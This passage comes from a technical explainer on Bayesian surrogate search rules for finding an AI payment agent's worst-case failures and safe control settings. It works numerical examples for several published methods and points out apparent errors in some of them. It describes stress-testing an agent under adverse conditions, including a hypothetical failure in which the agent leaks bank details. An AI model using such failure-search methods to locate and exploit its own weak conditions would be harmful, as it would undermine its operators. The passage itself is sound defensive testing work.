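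An alternative for handling sudden changes is a *treed* Gaussian process, which splits the input range into boxes and fits a separate surrogate in each. In the tests by Gramacy and colleagues, it did slightly better than a deep Gaussian process on the mostly flat function described above, but worse on a five-input function that varied more gradually.

Gradient searches are hard to apply to both kinds of surrogate, so candidate sets are especially useful with them. However, tricands are still placed using distances in the original coordinates. If a deep Gaussian process stretches conversation lengths between 150 and 160 messages into a large region, that region may contain very few candidates, even though the agent's behaviour changes most there.

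## Choosing the next run

After each run of the payment agent, the program refits the surrogate, builds a new candidate set and updates its estimate of the worst-case curve. It then has to pick one of up to 15,000 candidates to run next. The standard formula for this choice in ordinary Bayesian optimisation works badly when the goal is to estimate a whole curve.

### Expected improvement

The standard formula, *expected improvement*, scores a candidate by how far its result is likely to fall below the lowest result so far, y_min. If the lowest margin so far is −0.6, a run that returns −0.9 improves on it by 0.3, and a run that returns anything above −0.6 counts as no improvement. The surrogate gives a normal distribution for the result at x, with mean μ and standard deviation s. The score is the average improvement over that distribution:

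EI(x) = (y_min − μ) Φ(z) + s φ(z), with z = (y_min − μ)/s.

As before, φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution. A small fall in the mean raises the score at the rate Φ(z), and a small rise in the standard deviation raises it at the rate φ(z). A candidate can therefore score well because the surrogate predicts a low result there or because the prediction is uncertain.

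The December 2025 version of Kyger and colleagues' paper prints the formula with μ − y_min instead of y_min − μ. That is the form for finding a maximum, so a tester who copied it would run the agent in the conditions where it is likely to do best.

In the earlier example with three runs, the lowest margin was −0.6, at c = 25. Expected improvement is 0.11 at c = 30, where the surrogate predicts a slightly worse failure, and 0.06 at c = 38, where the predicted margin is higher but less certain. It is 0.0003 at c = 1, which makes sense if the tester wants the single worst failure, since a run there is very unlikely to produce it. But a tester who wants the whole worst-case curve needs W(1) as much as W(30), and maximising expected improvement would almost never lead to a run at c = 1.

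### A threshold for each slice

All the inputs that share one control setting make up a *slice*. Expected improvement fails for a curve because it compares the candidates on every slice with the lowest value seen on any slice. Ginsbourger and colleagues replace y_min with a threshold that depends on the control setting:

t(c) = max(y_min, estimated W(c)).

The estimate of W(c) comes from the posterior draws. The rest of the formula stays the same, and the new score is called *profile expected improvement*.

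Suppose a slice has two untested candidates. A has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and B has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1. (Unlike the payment agent's margin, this score has no upper limit.) The lowest result so far is −2, on a different slice. If the two values are independent, the expected value of the lower one has an exact formula:

μ_A Φ(−δ) + μ_B Φ(δ) − θ φ(δ),

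where θ = √(s_A² + s_B²) = 0.51 and δ = (μ_A − μ_B)/θ = 0.59. This gives 0.81, which is higher than −2, so t(c) = 0.81.

| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | Profile expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.000000000006 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | practically 0 | 0.01 |

Ordinary expected improvement would give this slice no runs as long as any other slice had a realistic chance of going below −2. The profile version gives both candidates a useful score and ranks A above B, although B has the lower mean.

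Running A also seems right if the aim is to reduce uncertainty about W(c). Before either run, the 95% interval for the lower of the two values is 0.22 to 1.07. If A returns its predicted mean of 1.2, the interval narrows to 0.70 to 1.10. If the tester runs B instead and it returns 0.9, the interval narrows only to 0.22 to 0.90, because A could still be much lower.

Without the max in t(c), the search would tend to avoid the least understood slices. The estimate of W(c) can be low simply because a slice has many untested candidates. In the earlier example, 100 candidates, each with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, gave an estimate of −0.25. Measured against that estimate, each candidate would score only 0.0006, because any one of them is unlikely to be that low. If the lowest result anywhere so far is 0.2, the max makes 0.2 the threshold instead, and each candidate scores 0.025,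 about 40 times as much.

### Packing spheres

Baccou, Monerie and Perales (2013) present a slightly earlier form of this score in *Plan d’expériences numériques adaptatifs pour les études mécaniques*, and thank Chevalier and Ginsbourger for suggesting it. This earlier form's threshold is the best predicted mean on the slice, so it needs no posterior draws. In the example above, the threshold would be 0.9, and A and B would score 0.08 and 0.04. A still scores higher, but by a factor of two instead of six, because this threshold doesn't account for the chance that A is already lower than B.

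Baccou and colleagues studied how densely a mixture of two sizes of sphere can pack. Their simulation scatters rigid spheres in a square box, holds two walls still and presses on the other two. The inputs are the ratio of the two radii and the share of the spheres' volume that belongs to one size. The ratio is the control setting, and for each ratio they looked for the volume share that gives the densest packing, so the curve they wanted joins maxima instead of minima.

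They first tested the method on a formula whose ridge of maxima they knew. They started with 30 evenly spread runs, used the new score to choose 70 more, and compared the result with 100 evenly spread runs. They measured error as the largest distance from any point on either curve, true or estimated, to the nearest point on the other. The error was 0.08 for the adaptive runs and 0.19 for the even ones, and the adaptive search needed 50 runs to reach 0.19. Ginsbourger, Baccou and their co-authors later used a packing problem of this kind, with frictionless spheres, to illustrate the version that uses posterior draws.

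The packing problem has only one input to optimise at each control setting, so a tester could plot 50 runs and see roughly where the ridge is. The packing result is therefore better evidence that the score finds the right region of a simple function than that the score would work for the payment agent, which has three nuisance conditions.

### Control setting first, conditions second

Ginsbourger's team picked whichever candidate had the highest profile expected improvement on any slice. Kyger and colleagues tried this and found that the runs still tended to cluster around the lowest point overall. They describe this as a weakness inherited from ordinary expected improvement, which often explores too little.

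The max guards against neglecting uncertain slices, but it probably also helps draw runs towards slices that might contain a new overall minimum. Suppose the payment agent has ten nearly independent untested candidates at c = 5 and another ten at c = 30, all with a standard deviation of 0.3. At c = 5 their means are 0.5 and the estimate of W is 0.04. At c = 30 their means are −0.3 and the estimate is −0.76. The surrogate is equally uncertain about the worst case at both settings. If the lowest result so far is −0.5, the max raises the threshold at c = 30 from −0.76 to −0.5 but leaves it at 0.04 at c = 5. Each candidate then scores 0.045 at c = 30 and 0.008 at c = 5. Without the max, all 20 candidates would score 0.008.

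Kyger's team therefore split the choice into two stages. After the starting runs, each round of their method goes as follows:

1. Fit the surrogate to all the results so far.
2. Build a new candidate set with fresh control settings.
3. Take 1,000 posterior draws, and use them to estimate W and its 95% interval at each of these control settings.
4. Choose the control setting whose interval is widest.
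5. On that slice only, choose the nuisance candidate with the highest profile expected improvement.
6. Run the system at this pair (c, u) and add the result to the data.

Suppose the intervals for W are 0.1 to 0.3 at c = 1, −0.7 to −0.5 at c = 25, and −0.6 to 0.3 at c = 50. The program picks the c with the widest interval, regardless of the curve's height. It therefore picks c = 50, where the interval is 0.9 wide, even though the worst failure is probably at c = 25. It then scores only conditions at c = 50, looking for those most likely to give a result below the current estimate there.

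Splitting the choice into two stages saves almost no computing time. For the 20 added runs on a function with two inputs, the two-stage rule took 1.05 minutes and profile expected improvement alone took 1.07. Both rules take posterior draws at the same kind of candidates, and these draws account for most of the computation. The split is therefore worthwhile only if it chooses better places for the runs.

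*Personalized Optimization for Computer Experiments with Environmental Inputs* (Xiong, 2016) proposed rules with the same two stages a decade earlier. In its motivating example, a doctor can measure something about a patient but not change it, and wants the best treatment for each value of the measurement. Xiong notes that ordinary expected improvement is not well defined on a single slice, because the slice may contain no runs and therefore no lowest result to improve on. Profile expected improvement estimates this missing value, but Xiong avoids needing it by using the *lower confidence bound*, which is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The program picks the candidate with the lowest bound.

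The choice of multiple can change which run the program picks. In the earlier example, a multiple of 1.28 gives bounds of 0.56 for A and 0.77 for B, so the program would run A. With a multiple of 0.67, the bounds are 0.86 and 0.83, and it would run B. Profile expected improvement has no such number for the user to set.

Xiong compared two ways of choosing the slice. One is to pick the control setting farthest from all those already tested. The other is to pick the setting where the surrogate's prediction for its most promising candidate is most uncertain, which is close to what Kyger's team do. Xiong tried both on six test functions with two to six inputs, adding 30 runs to a starting set of 10 or 20. Both generally gave better results than evenly spread runs, as long as the multiple was small. Choosing by uncertainty seemed slightly better than choosing by distance.

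The small difference is useful for testers because the distance rule does not depend on the surrogate's uncertainty estimates being accurate. A tester who distrusts the surrogate could choose the control setting by distance in every third or fourth round and probably lose little. Xiong points out that no straightforward mathematical tool exists for proving that searches of this kind converge on the true curve, so the evidence for them comes from experiments.

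### Tests on known functions

Kyger and colleagues tested the two-stage rule on functions with known formulas, so they could compare each estimate with the true curve. They repeated every test from 30 random starting designs.

| Function | Inputs | Starting runs | Final runs | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin, a standard test function | 2 | 10 | 30 | ordinary |
| A function of their own | 3 | 15 | 45 | ordinary |
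| "Squiggle", which changes much faster in some places than in others | 4 | 40 | 120 | ordinary and deep |

On the first two functions, they compared four methods: a Latin hypercube with the full number of runs, chosen in advance without a surrogate; ordinary Bayesian optimisation with expected improvement; profile expected improvement alone; and the two-stage rule. They recorded the estimated curve's root-mean-square error over control settings, its largest error, and the average width of its 95% intervals. They also recorded *coverage*, the share of control settings at which the interval contained the true W(c). Coverage should be about 95% if the intervals are accurate.

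On the Branin function, the two-stage rule and profile expected improvement did equally well, with the smallest errors and the narrowest intervals. The Latin hypercube did worst, and ordinary Bayesian optimisation came in between. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation benefited from the function's three equally low minima, which lie in different parts of the control range and are all worth visiting in a search for the lowest point.

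The methods differed more clearly on the function with three inputs, where the two-stage rule did best. In an earlier version of this test, which stopped at 35 runs, profile expected improvement did as badly as the Latin hypercube and ordinary Bayesian optimisation. In one example from that version, it used half its runs near the lowest point overall, so its estimate was poor over the rest of the control range.

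For the squiggle function, Kyger's team dropped ordinary Bayesian optimisation and profile expected improvement, and compared the two-stage rule with a Latin hypercube, using both an ordinary and a deep Gaussian process for each. The two-stage rule had smaller errors than the Latin hypercube whichever surrogate it used, and the smallest with the deep Gaussian process. An earlier test gave a similar result on a two-input function that was mildly uneven in the same way, using 20 starting runs and 40 in total. In that test, the choice of runs made more difference than the choice of surrogate.

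Choosing runs with a surrogate did better than spreading them in advance on every function, which is good evidence for that approach. The evidence for splitting the choice into two stages is weaker. Splitting tied on one function and did better on another, which the team had designed, and neither function had more than three inputs. The reason it did better does seem general, because on almost any function a search that stays near the overall minimum will reveal little about distant control settings.

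### Intervals that miss the true curve

The more accurate methods did not always give reliable uncertainty intervals. All four methods had coverage slightly above 95% on the Branin function, but coverage was too low on both harder functions. With three inputs, ordinary Bayesian optimisation and profile expected improvement produced narrower intervals than the Latin hypercube, but too many intervals missed the true curve. On the squiggle function, the deep Gaussian process gave the most accurate estimates but was overconfident.

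The size of the problem is clearest in a separate check on the number of posterior draws, which appears to use one search per configuration. With a deep Gaussian process, 1,000 draws and the full 120 runs on the squiggle function, the 95% intervals contained the true curve at only 20% of control settings. The typical error was small, at 0.077, but the intervals were narrower still, extending on average only about 0.053 either side of their centres (an average width of 0.106).

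An estimate with a small error and a bad interval may be adequate for a designer who wants a good diffuser, but a safety tester depends much more on the interval. If the estimated W(c) is 0.06 with an interval from 0.01 to 0.11, the tester might approve that setting, but if the estimate is off by 0.077, the setting could be a failure.

Kyger and colleagues suggest that more posterior draws might help, because they suspect that a flexible surrogate produces functions with narrow low points, which a small number of draws can miss. On the Branin function, coverage rose from 82% with 200 draws to 100% with 1,000. But on the squiggle function it fell from 48% to 20%, as the intervals became less than half as wide. One search at each setting can't establish a trend, but the only direct test with a deep surrogate doesn't support using more draws.

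The figures for 200 draws on the squiggle function also contain a mistake. They give a typical error of 0.263 and a largest error of 0.246, but a root mean square cannot exceed the largest value. The typical error for the Branin function with 200 draws is also 0.263, so this may be a copying error. It is therefore unclear how much the extra draws improved accuracy.

Another possible cause is the squiggle function. Its published formula is almost exactly zero at every control setting whenever the three nuisance inputs are large, so many candidates nearly tie for the minimum. The surrogate is slightly uncertain about each of them, and the lowest of many slightly uncertain values will usually be below zero. The whole interval could then end up below the true curve.

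Of the two explanations, missed low points would lead to false passes in a safety test, and near-ties would lead to false alarms. A few real runs at the candidates with the lowest predictions would help tell these apart, since a false alarm would give a result well above the estimate.

Overconfidence also misdirects the search, because the rule gives few further runs to a control setting whose interval is wrongly narrow. One protection is to reserve some runs for control settings that the rule has rarely chosen. Five or six of the payment agent's 60 runs might be enough for a rough check. No real result can be lower than the true W(c), so a single result below the interval proves that the interval is too high.

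### The diffuser

The engineering application was harder than any of the test functions, with six inputs and no known answer. After the 50 starting simulations, Kyger and colleagues added 50 runs using the two-stage rule and a deep Gaussian process. The intervals narrowed a great deal, but many still extended well below any simulated result, so much better designs than any found were still possible under the surrogate. After another 50 runs, the estimated curve had hardly moved, the intervals had shrunk again, and most of the added runs were on or close to the curve.

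They take this as a good sign, and it probably is. If the surrogate had been badly wrong about the regions being explored, new results should have kept moving the curve. However, the surrogate's predictions also determined which runs were made, so their agreement with the results is only weak evidence of accuracy in other regions. The same kind of surrogate also produced narrow intervals on the squiggle function, where coverage was low, so the shrinking intervals are not proof of accuracy.

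The team also compared their curve with designs from CADO, an evolutionary optimiser, which improves a population of designs by combining and altering the better ones. CADO had used 113 simulations to look for a *Pareto front*, the set of designs for which no other design has both a shorter length and a lower loss. These designs are a useful check because a different procedure chose them. A CADO design with a lower loss than the estimated curve at the same length would show that the curve is too high there. The comparison cannot show that the curve is low enough, because both programs might have missed the same good design.

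The comparison has other limits. Kyger's team repeated each synthetic test 30 times but ran the diffuser search only once, so it is unclear how much the result depends on the starting runs. The two programs also had different goals. CADO searched for good trade-offs between length and loss, while the profile method was meant to estimate the lowest loss at every length, including lengths that nobody would build.

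The diffuser also shows the danger of scoring only one thing. One simulated design lost just 9.2% of its pressure, but its walls reached more than 1,000 kelvin, so it might melt. The search didn't account for temperature, and the team plan to add temperature limits in later work. Similarly, a test of the payment agent that measured only misdirected money would miss a case where the agent paid every bill correctly but sent the company's bank details to a stranger.

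### Conditions the tests shared

In all of these tests, repeating a run would have given the same result. Kyger's team fixed the surrogate's noise setting at one millionth, so its predictions pass almost exactly through every result. If the payment agent sometimes fails by chance, the surrogate will treat one such failure as what always happens under those conditions. Its result can also become y_min, which can lower the scores of other candidates for the rest of the search.

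*Conditional optimization of a noisy function using a kriging metamodel* addresses this problem by proposing a criterion called PEQI for finding a curve of optima when a function's results vary from run to run. On test functions, PEQI did better than profile expected improvement when the noise was high. Kyger's team did not include PEQI in their comparisons, so nobody knows how well it would work as the second stage of their rule, but it seems a natural thing to try on an AI agent.

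The tests also used at most six inputs, all numerical. The payment agent has four, but only because the tester reduced its circumstances to an error rate, a message count and an urgency score. Six would be few for a realistic test, which might also vary the wording of the request, the order of the bills and the agent's instructions.

Kyger and colleagues designed their method for functions with one worst point on each slice and left other cases to future work. An agent could easily break this condition, for instance if tool errors and long conversations each caused failures of about the same size. The curve W(c) would still be well defined, but the search might use its runs on only one of the two causes. A company that fixed that cause would then find W(c) almost unchanged.

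None of the tests had a failure threshold either. The two-stage rule gives an interval from 0.7 to 0.9 the same priority as one from −0.1 to 0.1. That is reasonable for a designer who needs the whole curve. But suppose the threshold is 0 and a tester only wants to know which control settings are safe. The first interval, if accurate, already shows whether its setting is safe, so the tester would rather use the next run on the second.

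## Search rules that aim at the failure threshold

The two-stage rule of Kyger and colleagues is designed to learn the whole worst-case curve, so it can pick a setting that is almost certainly safe over one that may fail. Suppose the 95% interval for W is 2 to 6 at c = 10 and −0.5 to 1.0 at c = 40, on a safety score with no upper limit. The rule picks c = 10 because the interval there is wider. But if the surrogate's uncertainty is accurate and roughly normal, W has a 0.004% chance of being negative at c = 10 and a 26% chance at c = 40, so c = 40 is the better setting for a tester looking for failures.

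### Picking the setting with the least certain verdict

A small change to the first stage would redirect these runs. This adaptation for failure search is not part of Kyger and colleagues' method, and nobody appears to have tested it. Let p(c) be the probability, under the surrogate, that at least one candidate at c fails. The program can compute p(c) from the posterior draws it already takes. The simplest version of the rule picks the setting where p(c) is closest to one half, because the sign of W(c) is least certain there.

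This version can waste runs on trivial questions. If the interval for W at some setting is −0.01 to 0.01, then p(c) is one half, but a wrong verdict there would hardly matter. A better score takes the size of the mistake into account:

R(c) = min( E[max(−W(c), 0)], E[max(W(c), 0)] ).

The average E[max(−W(c), 0)] is the expected depth of failure if the tester approves the setting. The average E[max(W(c), 0)] is the expected margin that the tester gives up by rejecting it. A sensible tester gives the verdict with the smaller expected loss. R(c) is that smaller loss, and the program should pick the setting where it is highest. The program can compute both averages from the existing draws.

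| Interval for W | Width | Chance that W < 0 | R(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 4 | 0.004% | 0.00001 |
| −0.5 to 1.0 | 1.5 | 26% | 0.06 |
| −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.02 | 50% | 0.002 |

Each column of numbers is highest in a different row, so the three rules would choose three different runs. A tester who thinks a false pass is ten times as bad as a false alarm can multiply the loss from approval by ten.

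If repeated runs give the same result, one failing run determines the sign of W at its control setting. The program has to record this separately, because tricands exclude tested conditions, so the draws may miss a failure the tester has already seen.

The second stage needs changing too. Profile expected improvement favours conditions that might lower the estimate of W(c), even if they are very unlikely to fail. Suppose a setting has two independent candidates. X has a predicted margin of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and Y has a predicted margin of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. If any earlier run gave a result below 0.09, profile expected improvement is 0.009 for X and 0.005 for Y, so the program would run X. But Y has a 2.3% chance of failing, compared with 0.04% for X. A failure search could instead score candidates by their probability of failure, Φ(−μ/s). Setting the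 threshold t(c) to zero would also work, and would give higher scores to candidates that might fail badly.

Even with both changes, choosing c before u can lead to poor runs. One setting might have 100 independent candidates, each with a 0.7% chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is 50%, so the verdict is as uncertain as it can be, but a single run there will almost certainly pass and leave the verdict nearly as uncertain as before. Another setting might have one candidate with a 40% chance of failing and no other doubtful ones, so a single run would settle its verdict.

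*Targeted Variance Reduction* (2024) makes a similar criticism of two-stage rules for a related problem, in which the nuisance conditions vary at random. Two-stage rules don't score the control setting and the conditions jointly, so they can choose badly when the effect of one depends strongly on the other. The payment agent has this kind of dependence, since its worst conditions change with the confirmation limit. A tester who only wants one failing scenario can avoid the problem by scoring every pair (c, u) by its probability of failure and running the highest-scoring pair. The two-stage version makes more sense when the tester needs a verdict on every setting.

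### Mapping the whole threshold

Level-set methods, also called contour location, try to find all the inputs where the margin is zero. They run the system where the predicted margin is close to zero and the surrogate is uncertain. The most common score is the *entropy* of the pass-or-fail prediction,

H(x) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

where p = Φ(−μ/s) is the probability that the run at x fails. Entropy is highest when p is one half, and close to zero when the surrogate is nearly sure of either result.

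The earlier example, with three runs of the payment agent in conditions D, shows how this differs from a search for the worst failure.

| c | Probability of failure | Entropy | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.40 | 0.0003 |
| 17 | 65% | 0.65 | 0.0001 |
| 30 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 38 | 83% | 0.45 | 0.06 |

Expected improvement is highest at c = 30, but entropy picks c = 17. The agent passed at 10 and failed at 25, so a run at 17 would help locate the point where it goes from passing to failing. A tester who had not yet found a failing scenario would do better at c = 30.

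Booth, Renganathan and Gramacy (2024), in *Contour Location for Reliability in Airfoil Simulation Experiments using Deep Gaussian Processes*, explain why using entropy alone tends to cluster runs. A point on the predicted threshold has a failure probability of one half however small the surrogate's uncertainty is, so the program can keep testing beside earlier points. Many other scores are proven to bring the search back eventually to uncertain regions it has neglected. Entropy has no such guarantee, so a search that finds one part of the threshold may never look for the rest.

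Their remedy is to consider entropy and the standard deviation together. The program computes both for every candidate and discards any candidate that another one beats on both. It then picks at random from the remaining candidates, some of which are close to the predicted threshold and others far from any tested point. The candidates are tricands, with the same 90% rule for edge candidates. When there are too many, the program keeps some next to the runs whose results were closest to the threshold and chooses the rest at random.

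Booth and colleagues applied this to a simulated aircraft wing section near the speed of sound. The simulation had seven inputs: the angle of attack, the speed, the Reynolds number (which describes the airflow) and four numbers describing the wing's shape. A run counted as a failure if the ratio of lift to drag was below 3. They began with 100 evenly spread runs and added 400, using a deep Gaussian process as the surrogate, and repeated the search ten times. After 200 runs in total, the surrogate classified new conditions better than one fitted to 500 evenly spread runs, which saved nearly 12 hours of simulation.

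This is some of the best evidence for surrogate-guided failure search, because the simulator was realistic and had more inputs than the diffuser, and the search was repeated. But the failures were easy to map, since they all occurred at low angles of attack and high speeds. Booth and colleagues warn that their method may do worse than simpler ones if the failure region is very small or the threshold has a simple shape. On a test function with five inputs, a rival method that used entropy alone sometimes did worse than evenly spread runs, which suggests that a badly chosen search rule can do worse than using no search rule.

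Many testers also don't need a full map of the threshold. Suppose the payment agent has failed at c = 25 with 20% tool errors. Knowing whether the failures begin at 14% or 16% would help an engineer who wants to fix them, but it would not change the conclusion that the agent can fail at c = 25. With four inputs, the threshold is a three-dimensional surface, and a method that tries to map all of it will use many runs on details like this.

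### Estimating how often the system fails

To estimate how often failures will occur in use, the tester needs a model of how common each set of conditions is. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) combines such a model with a surrogate. The method needs only a pass or a fail from each run, not a numerical margin. The surrogate is a Gaussian process whose output passes through an S-shaped function to give a predicted probability of failure, q(x).

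Let w(x) be how common the conditions x are in use. In round t, the program picks three new runs, one by each of these rules:

1. **Explore:** maximise s(x) · w(x)^(1/αt), where α is a constant. This favours uncertain conditions that are also common.
2. **Refine the threshold:** maximise [q(x)(1 − q(x)) + 0.1 s(x)] · w(x)^(1/αt). The product q(1 − q) is highest where a failure is as likely as a pass.
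3. **Sample failures:** draw at random from the conditions that the surrogate predicts may fail, favouring common ones.

The exponent 1/αt shrinks over the rounds, so the first two rules gradually give less weight to how common the conditions are. Moss and colleagues argue that the program will therefore explore the whole input space in the limit. This is reassuring for a very long search, but not for one of 60 runs.

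After the last round, the program uses the surrogate to predict which points on a fine grid of conditions will fail. It estimates the failure probability as the total weight w of those points divided by the total weight of all the grid points. This takes no further runs of the real system, but any error in the surrogate or in w directly affects the estimate.

The main test was on a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's front camera. A flight simulator produced the images from two inputs, the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway, and a run counted as a failure if the network missed the runway. In 999 runs, the method found 571 failures. It estimated the failure probability in normal use at 0.0058, and the estimate had settled after just over 400 runs.

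Moss and colleagues point out that 999 runs sampled from normal conditions would be expected to find only about 6 failures. They did not carry out those runs, and the figure is 999 × 0.0058, which relies on the method's own estimate of the failure probability. The comparison also makes finding failures look harder than it probably was. One of their artificial test problems copies the approximate shape of the detector's failure region, and about a third of evenly spread runs failed on it. If the detector is similar, a plain grid of 999 runs would have found around 330 failures. The surrogate's advantage was clearer in estimating the failure probability. On that artificial problem, its estimate was off by 0.7%, compared with 26% to 58% when the same surrogate used evenly spread runs.

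An experiment with two separate failure regions shows why the three rules work better together. Moss and colleagues gave each search 90 runs and repeated it five times.

| Rules used | Share of runs that failed | Error in the estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Explore only | 4% | 4% |
| Refine the threshold only | 41% | 94% |
| Sample failures only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

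Sampling points that were predicted to fail found by far the most failures. Exploring found few, but gave a much better estimate. Finding more failures of a known kind is easy and teaches the tester little, so the number of failures is a poor way to compare search methods unless it counts distinct kinds.

The method also handles systems that sometimes pass and sometimes fail under the same conditions, as AI agents do. In a simulated navigation task with one input, about 9% of the runs the method chose produced a failure that occurred in only 0.041% of ordinary runs. For such systems, the method estimates the failure probability from the observed results, weighting them to correct for how it chose the runs.

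### Finding the safest setting

A company may only want the best guaranteed setting, where the worst-case margin is highest, and Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, present an algorithm for finding it, called StableOpt. The algorithm gives every pair (c, u) an upper and a lower confidence bound:

upper(c, u) = μ(c, u) + √β · s(c, u)

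lower(c, u) = μ(c, u) − √β · s(c, u).

The number β sets how cautious the bounds are. In each round, StableOpt makes two choices:

c_t = the c that maximises min over u of upper(c, u)

u_t = the u that minimises lower(c_t, u).

StableOpt is optimistic about the control setting, picking the one that could still turn out to have the best worst case. It is then pessimistic about the conditions, running that setting under those that could do the most damage. Only its final recommendation is cautious about both. Of the settings it has tried, it reports the one with the highest guaranteed margin, where a setting's guaranteed margin is the minimum over u of lower(c, u).

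These made-up bounds for the payment agent show how it works.

| c | Mild conditions | Harsh conditions | Lowest upper bound | Lowest lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 25 | 0.8 to 1.0 | −0.9 to 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| 50 | 0.5 to 0.9 | −0.4 to 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.4 |

StableOpt picks c = 25, whose worst case could be as good as 0.8, and runs the agent there in harsh conditions. If the margin is −0.6, StableOpt rules out that setting and tries c = 10 next. It will probably never run c = 50, because the worst case there cannot be as good as the 0.5 that c = 10 might achieve. The company would then not know whether c = 50 is safe, which is fine if it is willing to deploy c = 10, but not if users can change the limit themselves.

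StableOpt has the strongest guarantee of the methods discussed here. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the worst case of the reported setting is within η of the best possible one after T runs, provided that

T / (β_T γ_T) ≥ 8 / (η² log(1 + 1/v)).

Here v is the variance of the noise in each run, and γ_T is the most information that T runs could give about the function. The proof assumes that the kernel is correct and that a measure of the function's complexity is at most B. It uses

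β_T = (B + √(2v(γ_{T−1} + log(e/ξ))))².

Since γ_T is at least ½ log(1 + 1/v), its value for a single run, and β_T is at least B², the condition implies T ≥ 4B²/η². B must be at least as large as the largest margin, so if margins can reach 1 and the tester wants an accuracy of 0.1, the theorem requires at least 400 runs. The actual requirement is higher because γ_T grows with the number of runs. StableOpt may still work well with 60 runs, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

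Bogunovic and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of runs any method needs when an adversary can move the chosen setting by a limited distance. With the very smooth kernel from the earlier examples and p inputs, the number of runs needed to reach accuracy η must grow at least as fast as (1/η²)(log 1/η)^(p/2), while StableOpt needs about (1/η²)(log 1/η)^(2p). For four inputs, improving the accuracy from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies the lower bound by about 7 and the number StableOpt needs by about 33. With a rougher Matérn kernel of the kind that Booth and colleagues use, the same improvement multiplies the lower bound by about 12.

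The proof of the lower bound uses functions with narrow valleys of bad results, which the adversary can reach but which take many runs to find. These valleys resemble the small pockets of failure described earlier, and the bound means that no acquisition rule can avoid the many runs needed to find them.

In their experiments, Bogunovic and colleagues set √β to a constant 2 because the theoretical value was too conservative. On a function with two inputs, the best ordinary point scored 20.8, but a small adversarial change could reduce this to −22.3. The most robust point had a worst case of −4.3. Over 100 repetitions of 100 runs each, StableOpt clearly beat the alternatives, which included random runs and an ordinary search that ignored the adversary. However, the surrogate's length scales came from 500 additional points of the function, more than a tester with 60 runs could collect.

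A simulated robot test is closer to a tester's situation because the program had to learn the length scales during the search. The robot had to push an object close to both of two possible targets. StableOpt did better than its competitors except in some of the earliest rounds. But finding the worst target for a given push was easy because there were only two. Finding the worst conditions for the payment agent would be much harder because its nuisance conditions form a continuous three-dimensional space.

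### Which tides rule out a flood

A profile curve can also separate safe settings from unsafe ones after the runs are finished. Azzimonti and colleagues did this for the French Atlantic coast near La Rochelle, which flooded during a storm in 2010. Their simulator takes 30 to 60 minutes to calculate the flooded area from five inputs: the height of high tide, the peak of the storm surge, the time between the two, and how long the surge takes to rise and to fall.

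For each tide height, they estimated the largest flood that any combination of the other four inputs could cause, to see which heights rule out a flood of a given size. The surrogate's mean prediction ruled out floods above a threshold of 6.5 million square metres for all high tides below about 2.5 metres. The 90% interval put this limit between about 2.4 and 2.6 metres. The same analysis for the surge put its limit between about 1.2 and 1.4 metres. For the rise and fall times, it ruled out no values, so neither input is useful to scan.

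The interval for the tide may be too narrow because the posterior draws were approximate. A mathematical bound that allows for the approximation ruled out only tides below about 1.5 metres. Azzimonti and colleagues describe this bound as very conservative, so the true limit may well be close to 2.5 metres, but the limit that can be guaranteed is about a metre lower.

They also scanned tide and surge together, looking at the smallest flood for each combination to find those that cause a flood whatever the other inputs are. The surrogate predicted that tides above about 3.2 metres would always cause a flood with a moderate surge, but not with the very highest surges. That makes no physical sense, since a higher surge should never reduce a flood. The surrogate's uncertainty was large in that region, and they concluded that more runs were needed there. A tester could check a payment agent's results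 in the same way. If the surrogate predicts that the agent becomes safer as tool errors increase, the prediction may be right, but it should be checked with a few runs before anyone relies on it.

These results came from a fixed set of simulations, not an adaptive search. Azzimonti and colleagues ran the simulator at 500 evenly spread points and fitted the surrogate to the first 200 that caused any flooding. The full 500 runs amount to 250 to 500 hours of computing on one processor. An adaptive rule might have needed fewer runs, but a tester can use evenly spread runs to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the runs were made.

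### Choosing a rule for a small budget

These rules can all use the same results, so a tester can switch rules partway through without repeating runs. With 60 runs of the payment agent, it seems reasonable to begin with 20 evenly spread ones and then run the pairs most likely to fail until one does. After that, the tester could use R(c) to settle the verdicts on other settings, and keep a few runs for settings that the surrogate predicts are safe. Nobody has tested this sequence. Most of these rules use a measure of how close each run came to failing, so a numerical margin is worth recording even if the company only cares about passes and failures.

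| Goal | Rule for the next run | Where most runs go |
|---|---|---|
| Find the single worst failure | Highest expected improvement | Near the lowest margin found so far |
| Learn W at every setting | Widest interval for W, then highest profile expected improvement (Kyger and colleagues) | Settings where W is uncertain, even if they are clearly safe |
| Find any failing scenario | Highest probability of failure over all pairs (c, u) | Conditions that the surrogate expects to fail |
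| Decide which settings are safe | Highest R(c), then highest probability of failure (untested adaptation) | Settings where a wrong verdict would be costly |
| Map the failure threshold | Random choice among candidates that no other beats on both entropy and uncertainty (Booth and colleagues) | Both sides of the threshold, and large untested gaps |
| Estimate how often failures occur | One run each for exploring, refining the threshold and sampling failures (Moss and colleagues) | Common conditions, especially those predicted to fail |
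| Find the safest setting | Best possible worst case, then the most threatening conditions (Bogunovic and colleagues) | Settings that could still be the safest |

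## Turning an AI evaluation into a function a surrogate can model

Most of these search rules assume that a run takes a few numbers as input and returns one number, and that repeating the run would return the same number. In a real AI evaluation, some conditions are categories or text, and an agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time. A run must also be expensive enough to make a surrogate worthwhile.

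### What one run costs

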